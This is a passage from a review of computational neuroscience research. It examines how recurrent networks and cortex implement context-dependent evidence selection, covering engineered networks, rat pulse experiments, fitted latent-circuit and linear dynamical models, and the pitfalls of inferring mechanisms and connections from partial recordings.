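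This is good evidence that the scores measure something real about the models people build. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, since two networks can improve at a task and develop activity that resembles a brain's while working differently. Feather and colleagues recommend using several measures and acknowledge that a model may pass because the data are too poor to reveal its faults.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models against the brain-to-brain ceiling, using brain scans of ten people watching short videos. When scored by linear prediction, the best models reached or passed the ceiling in almost every visual region. Several models with different designs and training had practically equal scores.

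A stricter test then used the fact that each region of the visual cortex resembles some regions more than others, in a pattern that is very stable from person to person. A model layer that matches one region should therefore reproduce that region's resemblances to all the others. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models with equal scores on the ordinary test differed sharply on this one. These models learned much harder tasks than the networks discussed above, so the result casts some doubt on the idea that hard tasks make convergence with the brain inevitable. It does not refute the theorems, because large vision models are unlikely to be minimal.

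### Task or training method

Trained networks can agree because of the task or because of how people train them, and the surveys give reasons to suspect the training. Huang and colleagues made networks agree more by enlarging them or penalising dense connections, without changing the task. Braun and colleagues similarly see the agreement produced by small weights as a bias towards certain solutions, which can come from a penalty or from the learning method itself.

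The best way to separate the two is to change the training and see what remains. The fixed points of the memory task pass this test fairly well, since they appeared across the designs and settings of the 2019 survey. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained every network by gradient descent and penalised large weights, if only slightly, so some of the agreement may require both.

A feature that comes from the training method may still be relevant to brains if brains are under a similar pressure. For instance, the strengths of real synapses fluctuate, so cortex may favour solutions that tolerate noise in the weights, much as a network with a weight penalty does. This would be a reason to expect the two to resemble each other, but the explanation would then depend on synaptic noise as well as the task, and would need evidence about synapses.

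Surveys also count only the solutions that training finds. A mechanism that never appears in thousands of networks may be impossible, or it may be hard to reach by gradient descent from small random weights. Training more networks in the same way cannot settle which is true, but building a network that uses the missing mechanism would show that it is possible.

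## Networks built to use different mechanisms, and a test in rats

Pagan and colleagues worked out which mechanisms could in principle solve the context task, then built networks to use each of them, including mechanisms that training almost never produces. They also trained rats on a version of the task and looked for signs that different animals solve it differently. Mante and Sussillo, who worked on the 2013 study, are coauthors.

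### Three ways for context to act

Near a line attractor, the lasting effect of a pulse of evidence is **s**·**i**, the selection vector multiplied into the input. To select a feature, a network must make this number larger when the feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference between the two contexts can always be written as

$$\mathbf s_{\text{rel}}\cdot\mathbf i_{\text{rel}}-\mathbf s_{\text{irr}}\cdot\mathbf i_{\text{irr}}=\bar{\mathbf s}\cdot\Delta\mathbf i+\Delta\mathbf s\cdot\bar{\mathbf i}$$

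where a bar means the average over the two contexts and Δ means the relevant value minus the irrelevant one. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the cross terms cancel. The first term is input modulation and the second is selection vector modulation.

Pagan and colleagues then divided Δ**i** into a part that points along the choice axis and a part perpendicular to it. The first part gives direct input modulation, in which context changes how far a pulse immediately moves the state along the line. The perpendicular part gives indirect input modulation, in which context changes how far the pulse pushes the state sideways, which the recurrent connections then convert into movement along the line. Every network that solves the task with parallel line attractors in the two contexts uses some mixture of direct input modulation, indirect input modulation and selection vector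 modulation. The percentage of each mechanism determines the network's position in a triangle whose corners are the pure mechanisms.

A system with three axes shows what each pure mechanism looks like. Let the choice axis be **c** = (1, 0, 0), measure time in units of the time constant, and let

$$\frac{d\mathbf r}{dt}=-\left(\mathbf r-\mathbf c\,(\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf r)\right)$$

If **s**·**c** = 1, then **s**·**r** never changes, and the state after a pulse **i** is

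$$\mathbf r(t)=e^{-t}\,\mathbf i+\left(1-e^{-t}\right)(\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i)\,\mathbf c$$

The table gives one network for each mechanism, with the relevant context before the slash and the irrelevant one after it.

| Mechanism | Input **i** | Selection vector **s** | Choice position after a relevant pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | (0, 0, 1) / (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) / (1, 0, 0) | 1 − e^(−t) |
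| Direct input modulation | (1, 0, 1) / (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) / (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Indirect input modulation | (0, 1, 1) / (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) / (1, 1, 0) | 1 − e^(−t) |

In all of these networks, a relevant pulse eventually moves the state by 1 along the choice axis, and an irrelevant pulse moves it by 0. On the third axis, where an experimenter might look for sensory evidence, every pulse produces the same decaying response, e^(−t), whether or not it is relevant. The 2013 study found this pattern in monkeys and took it as evidence against early selection, yet two of these networks produce it by changing the input. A weaker response to irrelevant evidence would not identify the mechanism either. Pagan and colleagues point out that evidence can have a larger effect on the choice in the context where the response to it is weaker.

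After a relevant pulse, the choice position is 1 immediately under direct input modulation but rises gradually from 0 under selection vector modulation and indirect input modulation. A continuous stimulus hides most of this difference. After 13 time constants of steady input, the choice position is 13 under direct input modulation and 12 under the other two, and after the first few time constants all three rise at the same rate. To see the difference clearly, an experimenter needs isolated pulses at known times. Even then, selection vector modulation and indirect input modulation look the same on the choice axis.

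### Why the 2013 analysis could find only one mechanism

The 2013 network had the same input weights in both contexts, so it may not be obvious how context could have changed its inputs. But the slopes of the units' response curves, which depend on context, affect the inputs as well as the recurrent dynamics. With D again the diagonal matrix of slopes, the linear approximation for the firing rates is

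$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf r}{dt}=-\mathbf r+DW\mathbf r+D\mathbf i$$

A pulse therefore enters as D**i**, which depends on context. The 2013 team linearised a different form of the same equation, written in terms of **x**, the net input to each unit before the response curve acts on it:

$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf x}{dt}=-\mathbf x+WD\mathbf x+\mathbf i$$

Here the pulse enters as **i**, which is the same in both contexts, so the input modulation term is zero whatever the network does. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) explain how the two forms are related in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after the pointwise nonlinearity*. Both forms describe the same paths, with **r** = D**x**, and give the same lasting effect for every pulse, because the selection vector for **x** is D**s**. In the form used in 2013, the whole effect of context is counted as a change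 in the selection vector.

Two units are enough to see this. Let the first unit hold the running total and the second pass evidence to it, with

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the slope of the first unit is always 1, while the slope of the second is 1 when the evidence is relevant and 0.1 when it is not. In terms of firing rates, a pulse to the second unit is (0, 1) when the evidence is relevant and (0, 0.1) when it is not, and the selection vector is (1, 1) in both contexts. This is pure input modulation. In terms of **x**, the pulse is (0, 1) in both contexts and the selection vector changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1), so the same network appears to use pure selection vector modulation. In both descriptions, the pulse's lasting effect is 1 when the evidence is relevant and 0.1 when it is not.

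Both calculations are mathematically correct, but it was a mistake to treat the absence of input modulation as a finding about the network, because the form of the equation guaranteed it. The split between mechanisms therefore depends partly on which variable the modeller uses. Firing rates are a reasonable choice because they are closest to what electrodes record. But in these networks the slopes that change the input belong to the decision network's own units, so finding input modulation would not by itself show that an earlier brain area filters the evidence.

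The 2023 note works in discrete time steps, while the later analysis uses continuous time. This difference should not matter much. *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) treats the simple case in which every response curve becomes a straight line of slope 1, and proves that linearising and then dividing time into steps gives the same system as doing the two in the opposite order.

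*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) tracks the directions in which small changes to each input move a network's activity, without linearising around fixed points. Early in a trial, the directions for both inputs partly line up with the leading direction of the connection matrix. This alignment then increases for the relevant input and decreases for the irrelevant one. The result confirms that alignment between inputs and dynamics matters, but measuring alignment alone does not distinguish a change in the input from a change in the dynamics.

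### Why training favours one corner

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 tanh units from different random starts and used the firing-rate form to locate each one in the triangle. All the networks learned the task well, and most lay near the corner for selection vector modulation. So the 2013 description of trained networks was roughly right, even though its method could not have shown it to be wrong.

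The crowding probably has to do with how many routes context can alter in a network. In the two-unit network above, each unit receives the same weighted sum of the network's activity, scaled by its own factor. Such a connection matrix has rank one, and its selection vector always points along those shared weights, whatever the units' slopes, so context can act only on the input. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* reports 100 trained rank-one networks, each with 512 units, that solved the task this way. Their averaged paths still showed the irrelevant evidence.

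Selection vector modulation needs at least one intermediate stage between the input and the running total. If evidence can reach the total either directly or through one such stage, its lasting effect is

$$E_{\text{input}\to\text{total}}+E_{\text{input}\to\text{stage}}\,E_{\text{stage}\to\text{total}}$$

where each E is the strength of one link. A change in either link that leaves the input counts as input modulation. A change in the link from the intermediate stage to the total counts as selection vector modulation. A network with high-dimensional connections has many intermediate stages, and most of its links start from one of them and not from the input. Most of the places where context could act therefore contribute to selection vector modulation.

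To test this, the study trained 3,892 networks with no limit on rank and measured the effective dimension of their connection matrices, which is low when one pattern dominates. The rank correlation between effective dimension and the share of selection vector modulation was 0.92. Counting links does not establish how strongly a trained network will use each one, so the explanation is incomplete, but it fits the networks of Pagan and colleagues, which started from random connections between all their units.

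If this is right, the usual mechanism reflects both the task and the kind of network that modellers train. That mechanism would be evidence about cortex only if cortical connections were similarly high-dimensional and the brain used them similarly in learning.

### Building the missing networks

To fill the rest of the triangle, the team took trained networks and replaced the weights on their sensory inputs. This left the line attractors in place, because they exist between pulses, when there is no sensory input, and so do not depend on those weights.

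Let **w** be the list of weights that carry one feature into the network. In a given context the effective input is D**w**, so each part of the context effect is a weighted sum of the entries of **w**. For selection vector modulation, for example, it is

$$\Delta\mathbf s\cdot\bar D\mathbf w$$

Everything in this expression except **w** is known once the network has been trained. To build a network with pure direct input modulation, the team chose a **w** that made the direct term large, made the other two terms zero, and kept irrelevant pulses from having a lasting effect. Many choices of **w** meet these few conditions because it has 100 weights. Combining the weights for pure mechanisms gave networks elsewhere in the triangle, and the team could choose the mechanism for each feature independently.

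The engineered networks performed the task with accuracy curves like those of animals. When the team averaged the networks' activity over trials and projected it as the recordings had been, networks from all over the triangle produced paths qualitatively like the monkeys'. The 2013 match was therefore not evidence for selection vector modulation over the alternatives. The survey of trained networks had not revealed this problem because training had produced almost none of those alternatives.

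Researchers can also use the triangle to compare published models that look quite different. Rank-one models lie along the edge for input modulation, while the idealised version of Langdon and Engel's latent circuit model lies at the corner for indirect input modulation.

### Pulses of sound

The rats' task used pulses of sound because the timing of the pulses could distinguish some of these mechanisms. On each trial, a rat heard a cue indicating the context, then 1.3 seconds of pulses, which were brief tones played at an average of 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either low or high. In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if more of the tones were high and left if more were low. Most rats learned the task in two to five months of automated training, and they adapted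 to a change of context within four trials.

The team recorded 3,495 neurons from seven rats over 199 sessions. Five rats had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields, an area often compared with the monkey's frontal eye field, and two had them in the medial prefrontal cortex. Silencing the frontal orienting fields in three other rats impaired performance, so this area contributes to the task. The averaged paths resembled the monkeys', and irrelevant evidence was still visible in them. The choice axes in the two contexts were nearly parallel. The angle between them averaged 1.6 degrees and did not differ significantly from zero in six of the seven rats.

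For each neuron, the team used regression to estimate how a single tone changed its firing over the next 0.65 seconds, controlling for the rat's choice, the context and the time in the trial. They combined these estimates across each rat's neurons and projected them onto the choice axis. They then subtracted the response in the irrelevant context from the response in the relevant one and called the result the differential pulse response. Direct input modulation should make this difference appear at once and stay level, while the other mechanisms should make it grow. The team fitted a straight line to the difference and used the slope to summarise its shape. In engineered networks, the slope increased steadily as the share of direct input modulation fell, and the regression recovered the true responses well.

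The slope varied from rat to rat, with no typical value. A rat could also have different slopes for location and frequency, and neither slope helped predict the other.

Such variation could have been noise, since some recordings were small. One rat supplied only 54 neurons, while another supplied 2,047. According to the theory, the speed of the neural response should also affect behaviour, so behaviour could be used as a check. Suppose the rat decides by reading the position on the choice axis when the sounds end, and that the time constant is 100 milliseconds. Under selection vector modulation or indirect input modulation, a relevant tone 300 milliseconds before the end has 95% of its final effect by the time of the decision, but one 50 milliseconds before the end has only 39%. Under direct input modulation, both have their full effect. Rats with gradually growing neural responses should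 therefore give less weight to relevant tones near the end.

The team estimated this weighting from the rats' choices. Across the seven rats and two features, the slopes of the neural response and the behavioural weighting had the predicted negative correlation (−0.73, P < 0.01). The neural measure used tones from the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural measure used tones from the second half, so noise in shared tones could not have produced the relationship. The correlation was also −0.71 for each feature separately, but the statistical evidence was weaker (P < 0.1) with only seven points each.

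This is much stronger evidence than another resemblance between paths, because the theory predicted the direction of a relationship between two measurements that researchers would otherwise have had little reason to compare. It also explained variation between animals, which averaging would have removed. But the main result is based on 14 data points from seven rats, and the correlation accounts for only about half the variance.

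### What the rats' data leave open

The experiment measured how quickly context affects the choice axis, which is only an indirect measure of mechanism. A fast effect could come from direct input modulation, or from recurrent dynamics that settle faster in some rats. If a network using selection vector modulation had a time constant of 20 milliseconds, its response would be 95% complete after 60 milliseconds, and recordings in 20-millisecond bins could make it look almost immediate. It would also affect behaviour as a fast mechanism should, so the correlation does not rule it out. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish input modulation from very fast recurrent dynamics. They think, plausibly, that most of their rats' dynamics were slow enough to measure, because the speeds varied smoothly across animals.

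For slow responses, the data cannot distinguish selection vector modulation from indirect input modulation. It is therefore still unclear whether context changes the dynamics of the decision network or the evidence that enters it, a question the 2013 study had seemed to answer.

*Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* looked for a sign in recordings that might distinguish the mechanisms. Because selection vector modulation needs an intermediate stage, some units should respond to a pulse with activity that rises and then falls, unlike units that carry the input or the running total. Across the 3,892 trained networks, the amount of this extra activity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection vector modulation.

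However, the study found ways to make its own measure fail. Adding activity unrelated to the task disrupts the measure, and real brains probably have plenty of such activity. The study also built two networks with different mechanisms but the same neural activity.

The three-axis example shows how that can happen. Suppose the selection vector network receives the indirect network's inputs, (0, 1, 1) when relevant and (0, 0, 1) when irrelevant, and keeps its selection vectors at (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The change of input is now perpendicular to the average selection vector, so it contributes nothing, and the mechanism is still pure selection vector modulation. Yet after every such pulse, the network's full path is identical to the indirect network's. More neurons or less noise would not tell the two apart, but a push along the second axis alone would. In the relevant context, that push would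 move the choice by 1 in the indirect network and have no lasting effect in the selection vector network.

The framework also assumes that the dynamics have a line attractor, approximately linear responses around it, and a choice axis that stays the same across contexts. The slope comparison further assumes that the response to a tone does not depend on when it arrives or on what came before, and that the rat's choice follows the position on the choice axis. The team found evidence in its own data that the responses and the axis are stable. But in 2021, Okazawa and colleagues found that choice axes in monkey parietal cortex were curved and rotated between tasks. Pagan and colleagues can allow for rotation by adding a fourth component, which turns the triangle into a tetrahedron.

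Early gating also remains in dispute. *Selective filtering of relevant sensory signals in parietal cortex* cites studies of primates and rodents in which parietal responses to a stimulus depend on its relevance, and concludes that sensory inputs there appear to be gated before they are accumulated. This may be true of parietal cortex but not of frontal cortex, and Pagan and colleagues allow that the use of gating may vary between tasks and individuals.

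### Training networks to be different

All the engineered networks kept their line attractors. Qian and Pehlevan asked whether networks could do without attractors altogether. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025), they trained a reference network in the usual way, then trained another on the same task with an added penalty for resembling it:

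$$L' = L + \lambda\,S(R_2^{\perp},R_1^{\perp})$$

L is the ordinary loss, and R₁ and R₂ are tables of activity in the reference network and the new network. The symbol ⊥ means that they first removed the activity that drives the output, because that activity has to be similar if both networks give the right answers. S is roughly the share of the reference activity that a linear map can predict from the new activity. They can then penalise a third network for resembling either of the first two.

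The direction of the prediction matters because, if the penalty instead measured how well the reference predicts the new network, the new network could keep a complete copy of the old solution and hide it under a large amount of irrelevant activity. CKA has the same loophole, and Qian and Pehlevan show that its score can fall almost to zero in this way. Like a high CKA score, a low one therefore can't prove whether two networks work the same way.

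They tried the method on the context task, the three-bit memory and a task that required remembering an angle during a delay. For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, varying the random seed and the size of the starting weights. All of these networks found the usual solutions: line attractors for the context task, eight stable points for the memory and a ring of persistent states for the angle.

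The penalised networks used oscillations instead. On the context task, they did not store the running total along a line of slow points, and the shape of their activity's path distinguished the contexts more than its location did. On the three-bit memory task, the first alternative network had no stable points for the eight outputs. The second had a fixed point near each output, but none was stable. On the angle task, the first alternative kept the remembered angle in activity that rotated throughout the delay, so the best direction for decoding the angle rotated too. The alternatives were also much farther from the ordinary networks than those networks were from one another when compared using DSA, which was not part of the training penalty.

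This changes how to read the 2019 survey, in which networks of every design held the memory at similar stable points. Training very often produces those points, but the task does not require them. They may still be the better solution under ordinary conditions. The penalised networks' outputs on the three-bit task had small visible imperfections, and on all three tasks the ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions.

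Outside those conditions, the alternatives sometimes did better than the ordinary networks. On the context task, the second alternative did moderately better when the noise was high, and it coped with longer trials. It also did better on the three-bit memory when the noise was high. On the angle task, the first alternative did much better when both the noise and the memory demand were high, but much worse when the memory demand was low. The second alternative never beat the ordinary networks on that task. These results show that unusual solutions can be more robust, but two alternatives per task are too few to show how often they are.

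For the context task, the ordinary solution looks more realistic as a model of the brain, because it represents the evidence along stable directions, as the recorded monkey and rat brains do. The first alternative did not represent irrelevant evidence consistently, so existing data count against it as a model of those animals, but they do not count against the engineered networks of Pagan and colleagues in the same way. The case for attractors is weaker in memory tasks, where several studies have found that the neural code changes during the delay. Qian and Pehlevan also suggest that a network could combine the two solutions in separate groups of units, which might make it more robust while keeping the activity of the whole population realistic, but they have not yet built one.

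## Models fitted directly to the recordings

Pagan and colleagues' engineered networks showed that several mechanisms can match the monkeys' data when researchers compare a few averaged paths by eye. The recordings contain much more detail, including the time course of every unit in every condition, and some of it might favour one mechanism over another. Researchers have therefore turned to data-driven models, which are fitted to the recordings themselves. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (2025) reports similarities between task-trained networks and monkey prefrontal cortex, but notes that such a comparison does not directly characterise the dynamics of cortex, and suggests inferring them from the neurons' spikes.

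Researchers can also compare two mechanisms by fitting a model of each to the same recordings. A model with more parameters can always fit better by reproducing noise, so they have to compare the models on held-out data, fitting each to one part of the recordings and scoring its predictions of the rest. Two groups have done this with the 2013 monkey recordings and reached different conclusions.

### Changing the dynamics or changing the inputs

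Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted linear dynamical systems to the averaged responses of 727 units in monkey A and 574 in monkey F while the dots were on the screen. The model is

$$\mathbf x(t) = A\,\mathbf x(t-1) + B\,\mathbf u(t), \qquad \mathbf y(t) = C\,\mathbf x(t) + \mathbf d$$

At each 50-millisecond step, the hidden state **x** is the previous state transformed by the recurrent dynamics A, plus the motion and colour inputs **u**, which act along the directions in B. The matrix C maps this state, a list of fewer than 20 numbers, to the activity **y** of the hundreds of recorded units, and **d** sets each unit's baseline. The fit estimates all of these from the recordings, including the inputs, which the 2013 team had designed by hand for its network.

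In one class of models, context changes A but not the inputs, as in the 2013 network. In the other, context changes B but not A, so the same evidence arrives with a different strength or direction. The classes correspond roughly to selection vector modulation and input modulation, respectively.

To compare them, the team left out one of the 36 displays at a time, fitted the model to the other 35, and predicted the responses to the missing one. This works because every display combines one of six motion values with one of six colour values, and the model learns an input for each value. It can therefore predict the response to strong leftward motion with weak green from other displays that contain one or the other.

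Both classes predicted the missing responses about equally well, and models in which context could change both A and B did no better. Models in which context could change only the starting state did much worse. The data could therefore rule out some explanations, but neither of the two that mattered most. Both classes also reproduced the projected paths from 2013. Even in models where context changed the inputs, those paths seemed to show irrelevant evidence arriving almost intact.

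The fits explained about 27% of the variance. The team had not smoothed the responses and had kept units that hardly fired, which would tend to lower this figure. As a benchmark, the team built a more flexible model in which an input at any moment could affect activity at any other moment by any amount. This model did little or no better, which suggests that linear dynamics were not the main limit on the fit. Other kinds of model might still do better, because this one adds the effects of motion and colour together.

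### What could separate the two classes

Fits that start from random parameter values can reach different solutions, so the team refitted each class 100 times and looked for features that recurred. The areas that supply frontal cortex with evidence can send the same signals in both contexts if context changes the dynamics, but not if it changes the inputs. In the second case, the fits show how large the change has to be. In monkey A, after the first 200 milliseconds, the motion input was on average 38% weaker when motion was irrelevant, and the colour input was 22% weaker when colour was irrelevant. The directions of the two inputs also turned, by about 33 and 25 degrees.

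Studies of attention have found changes of this size in sensory areas, as well as smaller and larger ones. The 2013 team saw no consistent effect of context in monkey A's middle temporal area, which is some evidence against the input explanation for motion. But frontal cortex may also receive motion signals from elsewhere, and a shift in the balance between sources could change the input's direction. Recording from the neurons that project to the frontal site would be a better test.

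Another way to separate the classes is to push the activity and see what happens next. Suppose the state has two numbers and the dynamics are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

A push of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) after one step, then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125). The disturbance doubles in size before it fades, although both eigenvalues are 0.5. If the 2 in the matrix were a 0, the eigenvalues would be the same, but the push would halve at every step. Dynamics that can amplify a push this way are called non-normal.

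The fitted models in which context changed the dynamics were strongly non-normal, and simulated pushes along several of the main directions of the recorded activity grew before they faded. The pushes faded from the start in models where context changed only the inputs, and models with both kinds of change fell in between. These differences were consistent across the 100 refits, and clearer in the overall size of the response than along the choice axis, where an experimenter might look first. Briefly removing the motion or colour signal from the display would be much easier than pushing neurons but, according to the simulations, would reveal only subtle differences.

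Both classes of model differed from the 2013 network in some of the same ways. In the fitted models, 35% to 55% of directions were slow, with time constants above 224 milliseconds, whereas a line attractor has a single persistent direction. Relevant evidence first drove activity along directions in which it rotated and decayed fairly quickly, and the choice signal later moved to slower ones. When Soldado-Magraner and colleagues ran the same analysis on a trained network of the 2013 kind, they found fewer slow directions (20% to 22%) and no sign of these two phases. These features of the cortical fits are therefore probably not just a result of approximating a line attractor with a linear model.

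That analysis also included, as a check on the main result, fits to a trained network whose inputs were the same in both contexts by design. Models with changing inputs fitted the network's activity as well as models with changing dynamics, so two mechanisms can fit equally well even when one is known to be wrong. The models with changing inputs did show signs of a problem, such as a very large number of hidden dimensions and extreme amplification, but neither class showed these signs when fitted to cortex.

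### A circuit of eight nodes

A linear system describes how activity evolves, but its hidden variables have no obvious roles, and it doesn't specify which signals excite or inhibit which others. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fitted a small circuit with labelled parts instead. It has eight nodes: two for the contexts, two for the directions of motion, two for the colours and two for the choices. Their activities **x** obey

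$$\frac{d\mathbf x}{dt} = -\mathbf x + f\left(w_{\text{rec}}\mathbf x + w_{\text{in}}\mathbf u\right), \qquad \mathbf y = Q\mathbf x$$

where *f* is the rectified response curve. The matrix Q, called the embedding, has one column for each node. Each column is a pattern of activity across all the recorded neurons, and the columns are perpendicular to one another. A neuron with mixed responses is then simply one that takes part in several patterns. The fit adjusts Q and the connections together, so that the circuit reproduces the neural activity and also gives the right answers in the task.

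Langdon and Engel tested the method on a trained network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. The circuit fitted the network's activity with an r² of 0.96 on test data. A high score was possible because the network's activity was simple, with 97.9% of the variance in its first eight principal components. In the circuit, each sensory node excited the choice it supported, and each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the other feature. In the motion context, for example, the context node suppressed the red and green nodes, so they could not drive a choice.

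As the fit had used only the network's activity, its connections could serve as a check. If the circuit is right, compressing the network's connection matrix W onto the eight patterns should give the circuit's own connections:

$$Q^{\mathsf T}WQ \approx w_{\text{rec}}$$

The correlation between the two sides of the relation was 0.89. The same relation implies that, to change the circuit's connection from node *j* to node *i* by ε, one adds ε**q**ᵢ**q**ⱼᵀ to W, where **q**ᵢ and **q**ⱼ are the nodes' columns in Q. This changes many of the network's connections slightly, in a particular pattern.

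When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes, colour began to affect the choices of both the circuit and the network in the motion context. When they weakened the excitation from the red node to the rightward choice, both made fewer rightward choices in the colour context. These tests are more demanding than the fit, because the circuit had to predict the behaviour of a network that had been changed after the fitting.

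They then trained 200 networks, fitted 100 circuits to each, and kept the best ten for each network. The ten circuits for any one network had nearly identical connections, with a mean correlation of 0.98. Circuits for different networks varied about four times as much and fell into three groups, but all three used suppression.

Langdon and Engel also found a turning selection vector in their networks, as in the 2013 account, where the network lets irrelevant evidence in and discards it by turning that vector. They regard the turning as a local, linear description of the same inhibition, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the circuit, a context node pushes an irrelevant sensory node below its threshold, where the slope of its response is zero, so further evidence has no effect. A modeller can describe this as a weaker input or a turned selection vector, depending on the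 choice of variable, as in the two-unit example of Pagan and colleagues.

### The same recordings, read differently

Langdon and Engel again found suppression in the monkey recordings, where signals along the circuit's motion and colour axes were significantly weaker in both monkeys when they were irrelevant. The 2013 study had found swings of similar size in both contexts and used them as evidence against early selection.

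Irrelevant evidence can appear suppressed in one analysis and not in another, even in the same neurons, because the analyses measure activity along different axes. When Langdon and Engel removed all the connections between the nodes, so that context could no longer influence the sensory nodes, the fit produced axes along which irrelevant evidence was much less suppressed, much as in 2013. They also trained a decoder to read out the motion signal in their 50-unit network, and irrelevant motion was plainly visible along the decoder's axis. Pushing activity along that axis barely affected the network's choices, while an equally large push along the circuit's motion axis shifted them. An experimenter can therefore find irrelevant evidence in a network that suppresses it along the axis that affects its choices, which considerably weakens the 2013 argument.

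The evidence that cortex works like the eight-node circuit is weaker. The fits had an r² of 0.88 for monkey A and 0.76 for monkey F, but only for activity within the circuit's eight patterns, which accounted for 11% and 7% of the total variance. The held-out test was also easier than in the linear study, because Langdon and Engel split each condition's trials in half, so the circuit never had to predict a display it had not been fitted to.

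Some of the suppression may come from the design. The circuit has to perform the task, its evidence enters through sensory nodes, and context can act only through the connections between nodes, so inhibiting the irrelevant sensory nodes is an obvious solution. Langdon and Engel tried to rule this out by shuffling the neural responses between conditions and refitting. The refitted circuits still performed the task, but their connections varied more, so the real recordings did constrain the fit. However, the test measures how consistent the connections are, so it doesn't establish that suppression would be absent without the recordings. A comparison with an equally small circuit that solves the task another way would have been more informative than the comparison with unconnected nodes, which cannot solve it.

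The monkeys' mistakes provide some independent support. If suppression protects the choice, it should be weaker on trials where the two features pointed to opposite targets and the monkey chose wrongly. It was weaker on those trials in both contexts and both monkeys. This links the circuit's axes to behaviour, but other mechanisms could predict the same result, because a monkey is more likely to err when the irrelevant signal happens to be strong, whatever mechanism normally limits it.

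The two re-analyses also differ on how much selection happens at the input. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found that partly reducing the irrelevant input was enough to fit the recordings, and that no reduction was needed if the dynamics changed. Their result is the safer guide to what these recordings can show, because they fitted the rival mechanisms on equal terms.

### Neurons that nobody recorded

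Both re-analyses used hundreds of units from an area that contains far more neurons. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, examined how unrecorded neurons can affect a fitted model. They simulated two networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes its signal to the next and no stage sustains its own activity. A chain retains an input only while the signal is travelling along it, so a longer memory needs more stages.

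They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear dynamical system with five hidden dimensions to each recording. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a line attractor, although the chain itself had none. Researchers usually score line attractors by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, and have taken values above 1 as evidence of an attractor. Both fits scored above 6, which means the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next longest.

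The reason is that a model with few dimensions cannot contain a long chain, so it can hold a signal for a long time only if some of its activity sustains itself. Qian and colleagues prove this for a simple chain driven by noise, when the recorded neurons are the last few in line. As the number of unrecorded stages grows, the best-fitting model approaches the true chain, except that a single loop replaces all the unrecorded neurons. The recorded neuron that received their signal instead excites itself with a weight of 1.

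The fits mostly err by finding a line attractor where the circuit has none, so it is risky to conclude from a fitted line attractor that the circuit has one. When the simulated network was a symmetric line attractor, the fit found it even from a small sample. Fits to nonlinear networks made further errors, including oscillations that the original did not have, and these errors appeared with four different fitting methods. Giving the fitted network extra units to stand for the missing neurons did not fix the problem. Researchers often make it worse by choosing the smallest number of hidden dimensions that explains enough variance, since a smaller model relies more on self-sustaining activity.

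The simulations were also an easier test than a real experiment, because the fitted networks had the right equation for each unit and the inputs were either known or pure noise. So the slow directions in the fits to monkey cortex may partly be substitutes for longer chains of unrecorded neurons. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), which inferred a line attractor in mice from a fitted model, says that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues later perturbed them in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024).

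### Inputs that nobody measured

Even a recording of every neuron in an area would leave its inputs unknown. Write the combined input at each step as **v**(t), so that **x**(t) = A**x**(t−1) + **v**(t). Now replace A with any other matrix A′. The path stays exactly the same if the input becomes

$$\mathbf v'(t) = \mathbf v(t) + (A-A')\,\mathbf x(t-1)$$

A suitable change in the input can therefore offset any change in the dynamics. Modellers prevent this in practice by limiting the inputs. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues penalised large inputs, allowed only a few input directions, and required displays with the same motion or colour to share an input. These limits are sensible, but the division between input and dynamics depends on them, and here they still left two explanations possible.

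Random variation from trial to trial can sometimes help, because it shows how the circuit responds to small disturbances that arise within it. Using this variation requires recording many neurons at once, but most of the units in the 2013 data were recorded separately.

### Connections inferred from activity

The latent circuit is used to claim that some signals inhibit others, which goes beyond describing dynamics. In *Nature Neuroscience* in 2020, Das and Fiete described a problem with inferring connections from activity. Two neurons driven by a third will be correlated even if they are not connected to each other. A good inference method should attribute that correlation to the shared input, not to a connection between the two.

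According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), Das and Fiete simulated a ring of neurons, all with the same pattern of connections to their neighbours, and scaled the strength of every connection with a single number. When the connections were strong, the network formed its own patterns of activity, and a wide range of methods wrongly inferred connections between unconnected neurons that were highly correlated. The errors remained even with unlimited data from every cell.

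Recording more neurons does not remove this error, because it comes from a mismatch between the equations that generate the activity and those the method assumes. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) calls such a mismatch inevitable in the real world. Strong recurrence makes the mismatch more damaging. When a few patterns dominate the activity, nearly all the neurons in a pattern are correlated. A small error in the assumed equations can then leave some of that correlation unexplained, and the method attributes the remainder to a connection between neurons.

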